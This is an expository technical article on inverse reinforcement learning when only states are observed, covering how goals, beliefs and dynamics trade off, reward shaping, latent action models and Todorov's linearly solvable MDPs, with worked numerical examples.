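# Telling a demonstrator's goals from its dynamics, beliefs and physical limits when only states are observed

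## What does a record of states show, and what does it leave out?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from a record of its behavior. The agent is called the demonstrator, and whoever tries to explain the record is the observer. Often the record contains only the states the demonstrator passed through, not the actions it took. The observer then has to explain the path by some combination of what the demonstrator wanted, what it believed its actions would do, and what it was able to do.

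Suppose a year-long motion log of one floor of an office building shows a woman entering every room except one. She may be staying out because she dislikes someone who works there. The door may have been locked, and she had no key. Or the door may have been unlocked all year, but she believed it was locked. The log would be the same in all three cases, but each case predicts different behavior if her situation changes. If someone gave her a key, she would go in unless she was avoiding the person inside. If someone told her the door was unlocked, she would get in only if her false belief had kept her out.

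Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) make the same point in general terms in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, drawing on what economists call the Lucas critique. A reward that reproduces an agent's behavior in the present setting may predict it badly when the setting changes, so an observer who wants to forecast behavior after such a change needs the agent's actual reward.

### The decision model

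Most formal work on the problem uses the Markov decision process, a model of an agent moving step by step through a set of states $s$ (which room she is in). In each state the agent picks an action $a$ (push the door, walk on). The dynamics $T(s' \mid s,a)$ are the probabilities that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to each next state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The reward $r(s,a)$ measures how much the agent likes taking action $a$ in state $s$. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its size.

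The true dynamics, $T$, describe what happens when this particular body attempts something, so they include both a lock on a door and a wheelchair user's inability to climb a staircase. The demonstrator's physical limits are the part of $T$ that determines which next states it could reach at all. The demonstrator also has beliefs, which may be wrong, about what its actions will do. These beliefs are its internal dynamics, $\hat T$.

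A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of each action in each state. The value $V(s)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onward, and the value of a single action adds its immediate reward to the value of wherever it leads:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

A strictly optimal agent always takes the action with the highest $Q$. That makes inference awkward, because a small change in the reward either flips the choice or leaves no mark on it. Much of the theory therefore assumes soft-optimal choice, in which better actions are more likely but no action has probability zero:

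$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\lambda)}, \qquad V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_{a} \exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how random the agent's choices are. With two actions worth 2 and 1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and 98% of the time at $\lambda = 0.25$. As $\lambda$ falls to zero, the agent's behavior approaches that of the strict maximizer.

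The formula follows if the agent maximizes its reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its policy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. ($V$ then includes the entropy bonus.) Econometricians derived the same formula by assuming that the agent always takes the best option, counting a random bonus on each option that only the agent can see. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, when the bonuses are suitably scaled, an observer cannot distinguish the two models from any record of states, actions and next states.

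### The inverse problem, with and without actions

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. Kalman had already asked in 1964 whether optimal control behavior reveals the coefficients of a quadratic cost. Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms start from a fully known policy, and the third starts from a finite set of observed trajectories.

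They also found that a large set of rewards makes the same behavior optimal, a problem they called degeneracy, which the field has worked on since. For example, a constant reward is consistent with any behavior because it makes every action equally good. To choose among the candidates, they picked the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This is a sensible heuristic, but the demonstrator's actual reward may not be the one that separates them most sharply.

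The problem is usually stated with much of the information already given to the observer. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, define it as learning the reward given both the dynamics and the expert's behavior. This is a modest assumption when the record includes actions. As Cao and colleagues point out, an observer with a long enough record can get the policy by counting how often the demonstrator took action $a$ in state $s$, and the true dynamics by counting how often $a$ in $s$ led to $s'$. If the record omits actions, neither count is possible, and the observer can count only how often $s'$ followed $s$.

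In practice, records often leave out the actions. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of imitation from records without actions, gives the example of a person who teaches a robot by moving its arm. The robot can log its joint angles, which are states, and the torques, which are actions, but many demonstrations don't allow such measurements. Video is the largest source of records without actions. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) lists gameplay footage, robot videos, screen recordings and human demonstrations, all plentiful online and mostly without action labels. Position traces also lack actions. A phone's location history doesn't include attempts to open doors, and a wolf's tracking collar doesn't record the turns the animal considered or its attempt to get under a fence.

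### One observable, three unknowns

A long enough record of states determines the observed transition law, which is the probability of each next state given the present one, averaged over the unrecorded actions.

$$P(s' \mid s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a).$$

In the formula, the observable $P$ depends on the policy and the true dynamics $T$. The policy in turn depends on both the reward $r$ and the demonstrator's internal dynamics $\hat T$, because a demonstrator chooses actions by what it expects them to do. The $Q$ that drives its choices therefore contains $\hat T$ where the earlier formula had $T$. This leaves three unknowns, $r$, $\hat T$ and $T$, and only one observable. The count treats $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ as known, which most of the theory assumes with little argument. Standard treatments remove one unknown by assuming that the demonstrator's beliefs are correct,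 $\hat T = T$. Estimating $\hat T$ from behavior is a separate line of work.

An example with invented numbers shows how the unknowns trade off. Identical first-time visitors each pass a door once, and one in eight goes into the room behind it. Soft-optimal agents occasionally try every option, so the example uses a room that people seldom enter, not one they never enter. Walking on is worth 0. Trying the door is worth the believed chance that it opens times the worth of the room, minus 1.95 for the effort. Nothing after this choice matters, and $\lambda = 1$.

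| Explanation | Worth of the room | Believed chance that the door opens | True chance | Visitors who try | Visitors who get in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 8 |
| Door usually jams | 7.78 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 8 |
| Wrongly thinks it locked | 7.78 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 8 |

A record of states contains only the last column. The explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning they predict exactly the same data. Counting how many visitors try the door would reveal that it is jammed, but the states don't show attempts, because visitors who push in vain end up further along the corridor, just like those who never touch the door. Uninterested and mistaken visitors try the door equally often, so here even recorded actions would not separate an unusual goal from a false belief. The equivalence does not depend on the particular numbers chosen.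 Schur proves that one stream of states does not in general determine even the policy and the true dynamics, let alone what lies behind the policy.

### What stays ambiguous when the actions are known

Suppose now that the observer has every action, knows the true dynamics, and knows that the demonstrator's beliefs are correct. The reward is still not fully identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not fix it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed why. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and add to the reward for each move the discounted difference in $\Phi$ between where the move ends and where it starts:

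$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is potential shaping, and it leaves optimal behavior unchanged. In the discounted return along any path, the potential added on entering a state is subtracted on the next step, so only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains, and no action can change that. Soft-optimal behavior is also unchanged, because shaping lowers the $Q$ of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, and a common shift does not affect the choice probabilities.

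A two-state case shows how misleading the result can be. A man is in the hall or the room, and at each step he can stay where he is or move to the other. He gets a reward of 1 for each step that begins in the hall and 0 for each that begins in the room, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. $\Phi$ is 0 for the hall and 10 for the room.

| Move | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
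| Hall to hall | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hall to room | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Room to room | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Room to hall | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Under both rewards, the man's best plan is to stay in the hall forever, for a total of 10, even though a naive reader of the last column would think he loves going into the room and hates leaving it. Stepping into the room and straight back out yields 9.1 under both rewards, and moving in for good yields 1.

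Cao and colleagues prove that for a soft-optimal demonstrator under given dynamics, and for any value function, exactly one reward produces both that value function and the observed policy, so the reward has one free number per state. With two states and two actions, the reward has four entries. The policy fixes two facts about them, one per state, and the two values of $\Phi$ account for the rest. Kang traces the result to econometrics, where Magnac and Thesmar proved a version in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, where the reward can also take any value in situations that have zero probability under the demonstrator's policy.

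As long as the dynamics stay the same, none of this affects predictions. Fu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a shaped reward can fail once the dynamics change. Suppose the observer has stored the shaped rewards by state and action, with 10 for "cross over" in the hall, and then the door jams. The true reward gives the man in the hall no reason to prefer pushing at the door to standing still, but under the stored rewards he should push at it forever, collecting 10 each time.

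### Two meanings of "state-only"

"State-only" has two meanings in this literature. State-only demonstrations are records without actions, which is what Burnwal and colleagues mean by state-only imitation learning. A state-only reward depends on the state alone, so the demonstrator cares where it is and not what it does there. Kang uses the phrase in this second sense. Either can occur without the other. Cao and colleagues note that Ng and Russell assumed a state-only reward in a problem where the observer knew the policy. In the example of the visitors at the door, the record contains no actions, but the reward depends on them because effort lowers it.

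Requiring the reward to depend only on the state can remove much of the ambiguity that shaping creates. In the hall-and-room example, any $\Phi$ that differs between the two states makes the reward depend on whether the man stays or crosses, so an observer who knows that the reward is state-only can rule out that $\Phi$, leaving only an unknown constant. In other environments, this works only if the dynamics let the demonstrator's actions lead to sufficiently different states. For example, an agent with only one available action reveals nothing about its reward, whatever form the reward takes.

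But the restriction does not make up for missing actions. Without the effort cost in the door example, only the room carries any reward. Visitors who value the room at −1.95 and know that the door is open then go in one time in eight. Visitors who are indifferent to the room try the door half the time, and if it opens on one try in four, they also go in one time in eight.

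## Why can one stream of states not separate choice from dynamics?

Under the decision model above, an observer who sees only states can estimate the observed transition law $P(s' \mid s)$ and nothing more. Any such law could come from a demonstrator with no choices or from one that picks every next state itself. The demonstrator's beliefs are correct in both cases, so the problem exists even without false beliefs.

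### No control and full control

Suppose the demonstrator has a single action in every state, and that action leads to each next state with the observed probability:

$$T(s' \mid s,a_1) = P(s' \mid s), \qquad \pi(a_1 \mid s) = 1.$$

Averaging the transition probabilities over actions gives $P$, so this world fits the record. Every reward fits too, since an agent with only one action makes no choices that could reveal what it wants. Knowing that the demonstrator has, say, four actions doesn't help, because all four could have the same effects. The distribution of states would then be the same whichever action it took.

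Now suppose the demonstrator has full control. For each next state that ever follows $s$, it has an action $a_{s'}$ that leads there with certainty, and it takes that action exactly as often as $s'$ follows $s$ in the record. Averaging over actions again returns $P$. This time the reward matters, and one that produces the behavior is

$$r(s,a_{s'}) = \lambda \log P(s' \mid s).$$

To check this, suppose $V$ is zero in every state. Then $Q$ equals $r$, and $\exp(Q/\lambda)$ equals $P(s' \mid s)$. These probabilities sum to 1, so $V = \lambda \log 1 = 0$, as supposed. The other rewards that fit differ from $r$ by potential shaping. Under all these rewards, the demonstrator makes some moves more often than others because it values them more.

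A longer record can't separate choice from dynamics. The probability of a whole path is the product of its one-step probabilities, $P(s_1 \mid s_0)\,P(s_2 \mid s_1)\cdots$, so if two worlds have the same $P$, any given path is equally likely in both, however long it is.

### A canoe at a fork

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose a woman often takes a canoe down a river that forks. A log of the canoe's positions shows it going left (A) on 70% of trips and right (B) on 30%, but doesn't record her paddling. She cares only about which channel she ends up in, and she chooses soft-optimally with $\lambda = 1$. Here are four explanations, with invented numbers.

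| Explanation | Chance of going left with each stroke | How often she uses each stroke | Worth of left minus worth of right | Trips left after someone puts a prize worth 2 on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers perfectly | 1 and 0 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.85 | 24% |
| Has no paddle | 0.7 (one action) | always | any number | 70% |
| Steers weakly | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 62% |
| Steers weakly against the current | 0.9 and 0.6 | 1/3 and 2/3 | −2.31 | 66% |

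If a person chooses soft-optimally, the log of the odds between two actions equals the difference in their values. For example, if a woman steers her canoe perfectly and takes the left channel at odds of 7 to 3, she values it $\log(7/3) = 0.85$ more than the right. If she has no paddle, the current determines which channel she takes, so the same trips carry no information about her preference.

If her strokes take her left with probability 0.9 and 0.5, switching strokes changes her chance of going left by 0.4, so the strokes differ in value by 0.4 times the difference in value between the channels. She uses the strokes equally often, so that difference is zero. She has no preference between the channels, and the canoe mostly goes left because of the current. In the last row, she uses the leftward stroke half as often as the other, so the strokes differ in value by $\log(1/2) = -0.69$. Dividing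 by 0.3, the difference between that row's probabilities of going left, gives −2.31. She strongly prefers the right channel but still ends up in the left one on 70% of trips.

So even the sign of her preference is open. With two strokes, it depends on whether 70% is more or less than the canoe would manage if she picked strokes at random. Random strokes would take her left half the time if she steers perfectly, 70% of the time in the third row and 75% in the fourth. The log doesn't contain that baseline. (A related one is the passive dynamics, how the state would move if the demonstrator exerted no control.)

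The four explanations agree on every trip so far, but once there is a prize on the right, their predicted share of leftward trips ranges from 24% to 70% (last column).

### Schur's proposition

Schur illustrates the same problem with a video of a television whose channel keeps changing. The video would look the same whether the set is broken and changing channels by itself or someone out of view has the remote control.

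His Proposition 4.1 states that one stream of states does not in general determine both the policy and the dynamics, even if the observer knows how many actions there are and ignores their labels. One counterexample proves this. In it, two next states each occur half the time. One action may always lead to the first state and the other to the second, with the demonstrator taking each action equally often. Or one action may lead to the two states with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, and the other with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, with the demonstrator again taking each equally often. No relabeling of the actions turns one account into the other.

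In Schur's example the demonstrator is indifferent under both accounts, so an observer who chose the wrong one would misjudge the dynamics but not the preference. The canoe example shows that an observer can misjudge the preference too, but only because its 70/30 split is uneven.

Schur also gives the general form of the problem. Fix a state, and put the effects of the actions into a matrix $T$ with one column per action and one row per next state. Put the action probabilities into a column $\Pi$. The observable is then the product $P = T\,\Pi$, and for any invertible matrix $S$,

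$$P = T\,\Pi = (T S)\,(S^{-1}\Pi).$$

The observer sees only the product, so $S$ can slip in between the dynamics and the policy without changing the data. The new factors have to be genuine probabilities, which rules out many choices of $S$ but usually leaves plenty. For the canoe, this step leads from perfect steering to the weak steering in the third row:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 \\ 0.3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 \\ 0.3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.5 \\ 0.1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

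Here $S$ is the matrix of weak strokes. No invertible $S$ leads to the case of the woman without a paddle, because a matrix with two identical columns has no inverse. Her case is still a valid way of writing $P$.

Counting the unknowns shows how much freedom is left. With $k$ actions and $n$ possible next states, each state has $k(n-1)$ unknown numbers in the dynamics and $k-1$ in the policy, while the record supplies $n-1$ known numbers. The canoe example has three unknowns and one known, and a case with four actions and ten next states has 39 unknowns and nine knowns. Schur proves that records from several sufficiently different demonstrators can remove this freedom, but one stream cannot.

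### Models that guess the actions

Despite this result, researchers train models to infer actions from video without action labels, and some of these models work well. The models infer latent actions, which are unseen choices, from the change between successive frames. The current approach comes from *Learning to Act without Actions* (2023), which introduced a method called LAPO.

LAPO trains two neural networks together. The inverse dynamics model takes two successive frames, $o$ and $o'$, and outputs a short code $z$, the latent action. The forward dynamics model takes the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame. Training adjusts both networks to make the average squared error of the prediction as small as possible:

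$$z = \psi_{\text{inverse}}(o,o'), \qquad \hat{o}' = \psi_{\text{forward}}(o,z), \qquad \text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert o' - \hat{o}'\rVert^2.$$

The code $z$ has to be small. Otherwise, the inverse model could copy the whole second frame into $z$ and the forward model could copy it back out, without error and without learning anything about actions. After training, the inverse model labels all the video with codes, and a policy learns to predict the code from the current frame. A final layer then learns from a small set of recordings with real actions how to translate codes into actions.

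*Learning to Act without Actions* reports that the codes reflected the structure of the real controls on all 16 games of Procgen, a set of procedurally generated video games. After further training, the resulting policies matched or beat the expert that produced the footage.

This doesn't contradict Schur's proposition, because the training objective builds in an answer to the question that the data leave open. The forward model makes a single prediction for each frame and code, so any change it can't predict from the current frame adds to the error unless the code carries that information. Training therefore favors the full-control explanation, in which every unpredictable change is someone's choice. This is reasonable for a game where the player causes most changes on the screen. But if the footage showed a canoe drifting without a paddle, the method would tend to label its left and right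 movements as two actions.

### What a linear version learns

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, replaced the neural networks with linear maps, which made it possible to work out exactly what ends up in the code. They describe each frame as a list of numbers $o$, and the next frame as

$$o' = o + q + \varepsilon,$$

where $q$ is the change the agent's action causes and $\varepsilon$ is every other change, including the movements of other agents. The inverse model is $z = Co + Do'$ and the forward model is $\hat{o}' = Ao + Bz$. Substituting gives the prediction error:

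$$o' - \hat{o}' = (I - A - BC - BD)\,o + (I - BD)(q + \varepsilon).$$

If the changes are uncorrelated with the current frame, training can choose $A$ to make the first term vanish, leaving $(I - BD)(q + \varepsilon)$. The product $BD$ can preserve only as many directions of change as the code has numbers, and the error is smallest when it preserves the directions in which $q + \varepsilon$ varies most. Principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, finds these directions. The loss contains $q$ and $\varepsilon$ only as a sum, so it does not distinguish the agent's own changes from other changes.

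The result depends on what else is moving:

- With no other changes and a code at least as large as the action, the code captures the action fully, although the model never saw a label.
- Random noise of equal strength in every direction does little harm, because it doesn't alter which directions vary most. In simulations with 128-number frames and 8-number actions, noise half as strong as the signal barely affected the result.
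- Other agents are a more serious problem. When their effect was half as strong as the controlled changes, the code picked up the controlled changes first. When it was twice as strong, the code picked up the other agents first, and no code size kept them out.

Suppose a robot arm's movements have variance 1 in each of eight directions, and a passer-by's have variance 4 in each of eight others. A code of eight numbers leaves an error of 8 if it describes the passer-by and 32 if it describes the arm, so training to minimize the error produces a code that describes the passer-by.

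Zhang and colleagues also found the opposite mistake. Demonstrations usually come from experts, whose actions depend heavily on what they see. Because the forward model also receives the current frame, it can learn the predictable part of the expert's behavior as if it were part of the dynamics, leaving only the unpredictable part in the code. In their simulations, the code contained less information about the action when the policy was more deterministic.

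This is a problem for inferring goals from such codes, because strong preferences make behavior predictable. A perfect steerer who values the left channel by 5 more than the right goes left on 99.3% of trips. A forward model that always predicts "left" is almost never wrong, so a code would add little. Her steering then looks like part of the current, and a stranger's dog running along the bank looks like a decision because its movements are harder to predict.

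### Changes the agent did not cause

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, trace the problem with other agents and backgrounds to the training objective. They split the state into a part the agent controls and an exogenous part that changes on its own, such as background clutter. They prove that in the linear model, if the exogenous part varies enough to show up in every direction of the frame, no code that minimizes the loss can be independent of the next exogenous state. The forward model has to predict the whole next frame, including the background, and only the code carries information from that frame. Leaving the new background out of the code therefore always makes the prediction less accurate.

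They then tested this on LAPA, an existing latent action model, using pairs of video clips in which different-looking robot arms performed the same motion. They computed a code from an original first frame and an altered second frame, then gave the forward model that code and the original first frame. If the code had contained only the motion, the model would have predicted the original robot in its new position. Instead, the predicted robot looked like the altered one. On a standard measure of image similarity, the prediction matched the original second frame 7.3 decibels worse than in normal use, which is about five times the squared error. It matched the altered second frame only 1.9 decibels worse.

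Lee and colleagues also trained the LAPA architecture from scratch on the same kind of robot video, with and without three remedies. The first adds real action labels as a training target. The second uses the code from one clip to predict the next frame in a paired clip. The third replaces raw pixels with the output of DINOv2, an image model that tends to pick out objects. In the table, an error of 1 in recovering the arm's movement is no better than always guessing the average, and a positive leakage score means the swapped prediction looked more like the altered frame than the original.

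| Training | Error in recovering the arm's movement | Leakage (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the next frame only | 0.42 | +0.69 |
| With action labels | 0.12 | −3.95 |
| With paired clips | 0.36 | −3.18 |
| With DINOv2 | 0.32 | −3.36 |

All three remedies stopped the leakage, but only the labels greatly improved how well the movement was recovered. Keeping the background out of the code evidently doesn't ensure that the code captures the action. These figures cover only the arm's change of position, because no version could recover its rotation or grip better than guessing the average. Each remedy also uses information that a single stream of states doesn't contain: real actions, a second view of the same motion, or knowledge from other images.

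Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, measured how much the problem matters for control. They recorded 5,000 runs of each of four simulated bodies, including a cheetah and a humanoid, and added moving background videos, a shaking camera and changing colors. LAPO did poorly on this footage. A series of changes to the method made the codes eight times better on a linear probe, which tests how well a linear formula can recover the real action from the code. But task performance at most doubled, and was only slightly better than with imitation learning from the few labeled actions alone.

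One of those changes enlarged the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. Nikulin and colleagues explain that the inverse model can't distinguish controlled changes from noise, so the best it can do without labels is to record all of them. A code that large contains the action, but mixed with the other changes, so finding the action still takes labels. Using labels for 2.5% of the data during training raised the average score roughly fourfold, to 0.44, where 1 is the score of an imitator trained on every action.

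Collecting more video may be a poor substitute for recording actions. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proved that when the background changes on its own, learning from video can require exponentially more data than learning from recordings with actions. Without such changes, some methods succeed on video alone.

Ordinary internet video adds another difficulty, since the people, animals and machines in it have different bodies. Garrido and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* that codes learned from such footage mostly describe changes at particular places relative to the camera. They still trained a controller to translate known actions into these codes, and their model then planned about as well as models trained with action labels. This result is useful for robotics but less useful for inferring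 goals, because a code for "something moved on the left of the picture" doesn't indicate whether anyone chose to move it.

### When latent actions are identifiable

There are conditions under which a latent action model provably finds the real actions. Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, considers a finite set of actions and unlimited data, and proves that each code then corresponds to exactly one action, so that only the names remain unknown. The result requires the following:

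- The next frame depends only on the current frame and the action, with no chance involved.
- For each action, a small change in the current frame makes only a small change in the next one.
- Different actions taken from the same frame always lead to different next frames.
- The frames in which the demonstrator takes a given action form one connected region.
- The regions for any two actions overlap.

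The model must also have at least as many codes as there are actions, and both of its networks must vary continuously with the frames. An extra loss term pushes the inverse model toward a single code for each pair of frames.

The connected regions keep the codes consistent. Lachapelle's example of an inconsistent code is one that means "left" in one situation and "right" in another. An inverse model that outputs a single code and varies continuously can't switch codes partway through a connected region, so each action has the same code throughout its region. Different actions must have different codes where their regions overlap, because the actions lead to different next frames there, and a forward model given the same code for both could not predict both correctly.

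Lachapelle offers this as an explanation of why discrete codes work well in practice, but the experimental results are more mixed. Nikulin and colleagues found that forcing the codes to be discrete made them much worse, even without distractors, though their experiments used simulated bodies with continuous actions, which the theorem doesn't cover. Garrido and colleagues found that the usual way of making codes discrete failed to capture the complexity of actions in ordinary video. *World Action Verifier* (2026) has since adapted Lachapelle's result to cases where the model infers the action from only part of the state.

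When the conditions hold, an observer can recover the demonstrator's policy up to the names of the actions. The observer is then as uncertain about the reward as if the actions had been recorded, and still cannot rule out potential-based shaping.

But ruling out chance also removes most of the ambiguity in this section. If the next frame depends only on the current frame and the action, different outcomes from the same frame must come from different actions. In the river example, the woman must then steer perfectly and prefer the left channel by 0.85. This assumption may hold in a video game with no randomness but not on a river, and we can't tell from the canoe's logged positions whether chance affected its movement.

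## Can an observer tell a state that was avoided from one that was out of reach?

A record of states shows that a demonstrator was physically able to reach the states it visited. If the office log shows the woman in a room, she could get into it, at least on that day and from where she had been standing. A single visit therefore rules out a door that stays locked all year. If the log shows no visits all year, either a locked door or dislike of the room could explain it.

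If the observed transition law $P(s' \mid s)$ is above zero, some action that the demonstrator sometimes takes in $s$ can lead to $s'$. If it is zero, then for each action, either she never takes it in $s$ or it never leads to $s'$, and the observed states don't show which. A visit to $s'$ also doesn't prove that she wanted to be there, since a current can carry a canoe somewhere its paddler didn't want to go.

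What we can infer from a room she never entered depends on how she chooses. A strictly optimal demonstrator never enters a room that is even slightly worse than the corridor, even if she can reach it. A soft-optimal one would eventually enter every room within her reach, so a room missing from an endless record would have to be out of reach. Real records are too short to support that conclusion. If she enters a room once in 1,000 passes, a log of 100 passes has a 90% chance of showing no entry.

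### The price of steering

The same question arises when a demonstrator visits a state rarely rather than never, because the state may be unattractive or hard to reach. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, described a class of decision problems, called linearly solvable, in which a single formula contains both factors.

The agent in these problems has no list of actions. It chooses the probabilities of the next states directly, and it pays for moving them away from the passive dynamics $p(s' \mid s)$, which describe what would happen if it did nothing. If it chooses the probabilities $u(s' \mid s)$, one step costs

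$$q(s) + \sum_{s'} u(s' \mid s) \log \frac{u(s' \mid s)}{p(s' \mid s)}.$$

Here $q(s)$ is the cost of being in state $s$, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if the agent doesn't change the passive dynamics. Making an outcome certain when it would otherwise happen one time in 100 adds $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ to the cost. Todorov doesn't let the agent assign probability to a move that has none under the passive dynamics, so physically impossible moves stay impossible.

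His simplest example is a coin toss. Heads costs 1, tails costs nothing, and the coin is fair unless the agent biases it, which adds a control cost. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.5 on average. Forcing tails every time has a control cost of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The best choice is to lower the chance of heads to 27%, for an average total cost of 0.38.

To find the best choice in general, let $v(s)$ be the total cost that the agent can expect from state $s$ onward, and let $z(s) = \exp(-v(s))$, which Todorov calls the desirability of the state. The agent then has to minimize

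$$\sum_{s'} u(s' \mid s) \log \frac{u(s' \mid s)}{p(s' \mid s)\,z(s')}.$$

This would be another Kullback–Leibler divergence if the products $p\,z$ added up to 1. Dividing them by their sum makes them do so and changes the total only by an amount that the agent can't influence. A divergence is smallest when its two distributions are equal, so the best next-state probabilities are

$$P(s' \mid s) = \frac{p(s' \mid s)\,z(s')}{\sum_{s''} p(s'' \mid s)\,z(s'')}.$$

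An observer can also estimate these probabilities by counting transitions, which is why they are written $P$. The agent goes to a state often if the passive dynamics tend to take it there, if the state is desirable, or both. When the passive dynamics make every reachable next state equally likely, the penalty for control is a constant minus the entropy of the agent's choices, and the agent behaves like the soft-optimal demonstrator with full control from the previous section.

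The model requires that control and chance be able to cause the same moves, a restriction Todorov considers significant. A motorboat can go upstream but a drifting boat can't, so the model covers the motorboat only if $p$ gives upstream moves some small probability.

### One record, any preference

An observer who knows $P$ but not $p$ can choose any positive function $z$ and find passive dynamics that fit:

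$$p(s' \mid s) = \frac{P(s' \mid s)/z(s')}{\sum_{s''} P(s'' \mid s)/z(s'')}.$$

Multiplying this $p$ by $z$ cancels the division, and normalizing gives back $P$. The chosen $z$ also has to be the desirability that some state costs would produce. In Todorov's model that means it must satisfy

$$z(s) = \exp(-q(s)) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\,z(s'),$$

and the observer can solve this for $q(s)$ in every state. Some of the costs may come out negative, which this version of the model allows. So every ranking of the states, including the exact reverse of the true one, is compatible with the record under some passive dynamics.

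Take a duck that crosses a lake from the same jetty every morning. It lands on bank A on 90% of mornings and on bank B on 10%. The passive dynamics are where the wind would carry it if it didn't paddle. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B and taking logs gives

$$\log\frac{z(A)}{z(B)} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} - \log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}.$$

The left side is the amount by which the duck finds B worse than A.

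| Where the wind alone would take the duck (A/B) | B compared with A | Landings on B on a day when the wind favors neither bank |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | worse by 2.2 | 10% |
| 90/10 | equal | 50% |
| 99/1 | better by 2.4 | 92% |

In the first row the wind doesn't affect the odds, so the observed odds of 9 to 1 come entirely from the duck's preference, and $\log 9 = 2.2$. In the last row the wind alone would give odds of 99 to 1 in favor of A, but the observed odds are only 9 to 1. The duck has therefore multiplied the odds of B by 11, and $\log 11 = 2.4$. A tenfold error in the wind's odds would change the answer by $\log 10 = 2.3$.

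The size of these differences also depends on how much effort steering takes. If paddling takes the duck twice as much effort as the model assumes, every difference in the middle column doubles. The middle row doesn't prove indifference either, because a duck too weak to paddle would be unable to steer, just like the woman without a paddle.

Even an agent that steers easily and has a strong goal may not change the passive dynamics. In one of Todorov's examples, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for every step until it reaches a goal. When every possible next state is equally good, its best choice is to exert no control. The formula compares next states by how well the agent can expect to do from each one onward, so Bank B might be the better landing place even if it has no food of its own, because it lies next to a meadow.

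### What an observer can learn once the physics is known

With the passive dynamics given, the inverse problem becomes much easier. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, developed a method called OptV that needs only pairs of successive states. It doesn't use actions, and the pairs don't have to come from unbroken paths. If $a(s')$ counts the recorded moves that end in $s'$ and $b(s)$ counts the moves that start in $s$, the method looks for the $v$ that minimizes

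$$L(v) = \sum_{s'} a(s')\,v(s') + \sum_{s} b(s) \log \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\exp(-v(s')).$$

This function is convex, so a computer can minimize it without getting stuck in a local minimum. It equals the negative log probability of the record with one term missing.

Dvijotham and Todorov write that the policy uniquely determines the costs in this framework, whereas in ordinary decision processes a continuum of costs fits the same policy. This holds because their method takes $p$ as an input. They leave the sum of $\log p(s' \mid s)$ over the recorded moves out of the log-likelihood, since it doesn't depend on $v$, but suggest that future work could use it to learn $p$ under further assumptions. Without such assumptions the term can't help, because if $p$ is free to vary, every $v$ has some $p$ that reproduces the observed frequencies exactly. The record is then equally probable under every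 $v$ when each is paired with its best-fitting $p$.

Their experiments gave the observer suitable passive dynamics. On a simulated pendulum, where the observer knew the effects of gravity and noise, OptV recovered the best policy with a relative error below one in a billion. They also tested it on grid worlds with obstacles, where the demonstrator chose from an ordinary list of actions, so the model was only an approximation. The recovered policy's cost was 6% higher than the best policy's on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% higher on a grid of size 40. These are good results for an observer who knows the physics, but they don't show how an observer could learn it from states alone.

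Dvijotham and Todorov also showed that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used method from 2008, implicitly assumes uniform passive dynamics. The method gives each path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, which is equivalent to the linearly solvable model with uniform passive dynamics. Used on the duck, it would attribute the whole 90/10 split to preference, whatever the wind was doing. They call this restriction particularly problematic for physical systems, where the passive dynamics are often far from uniform and a good controller exploits them.

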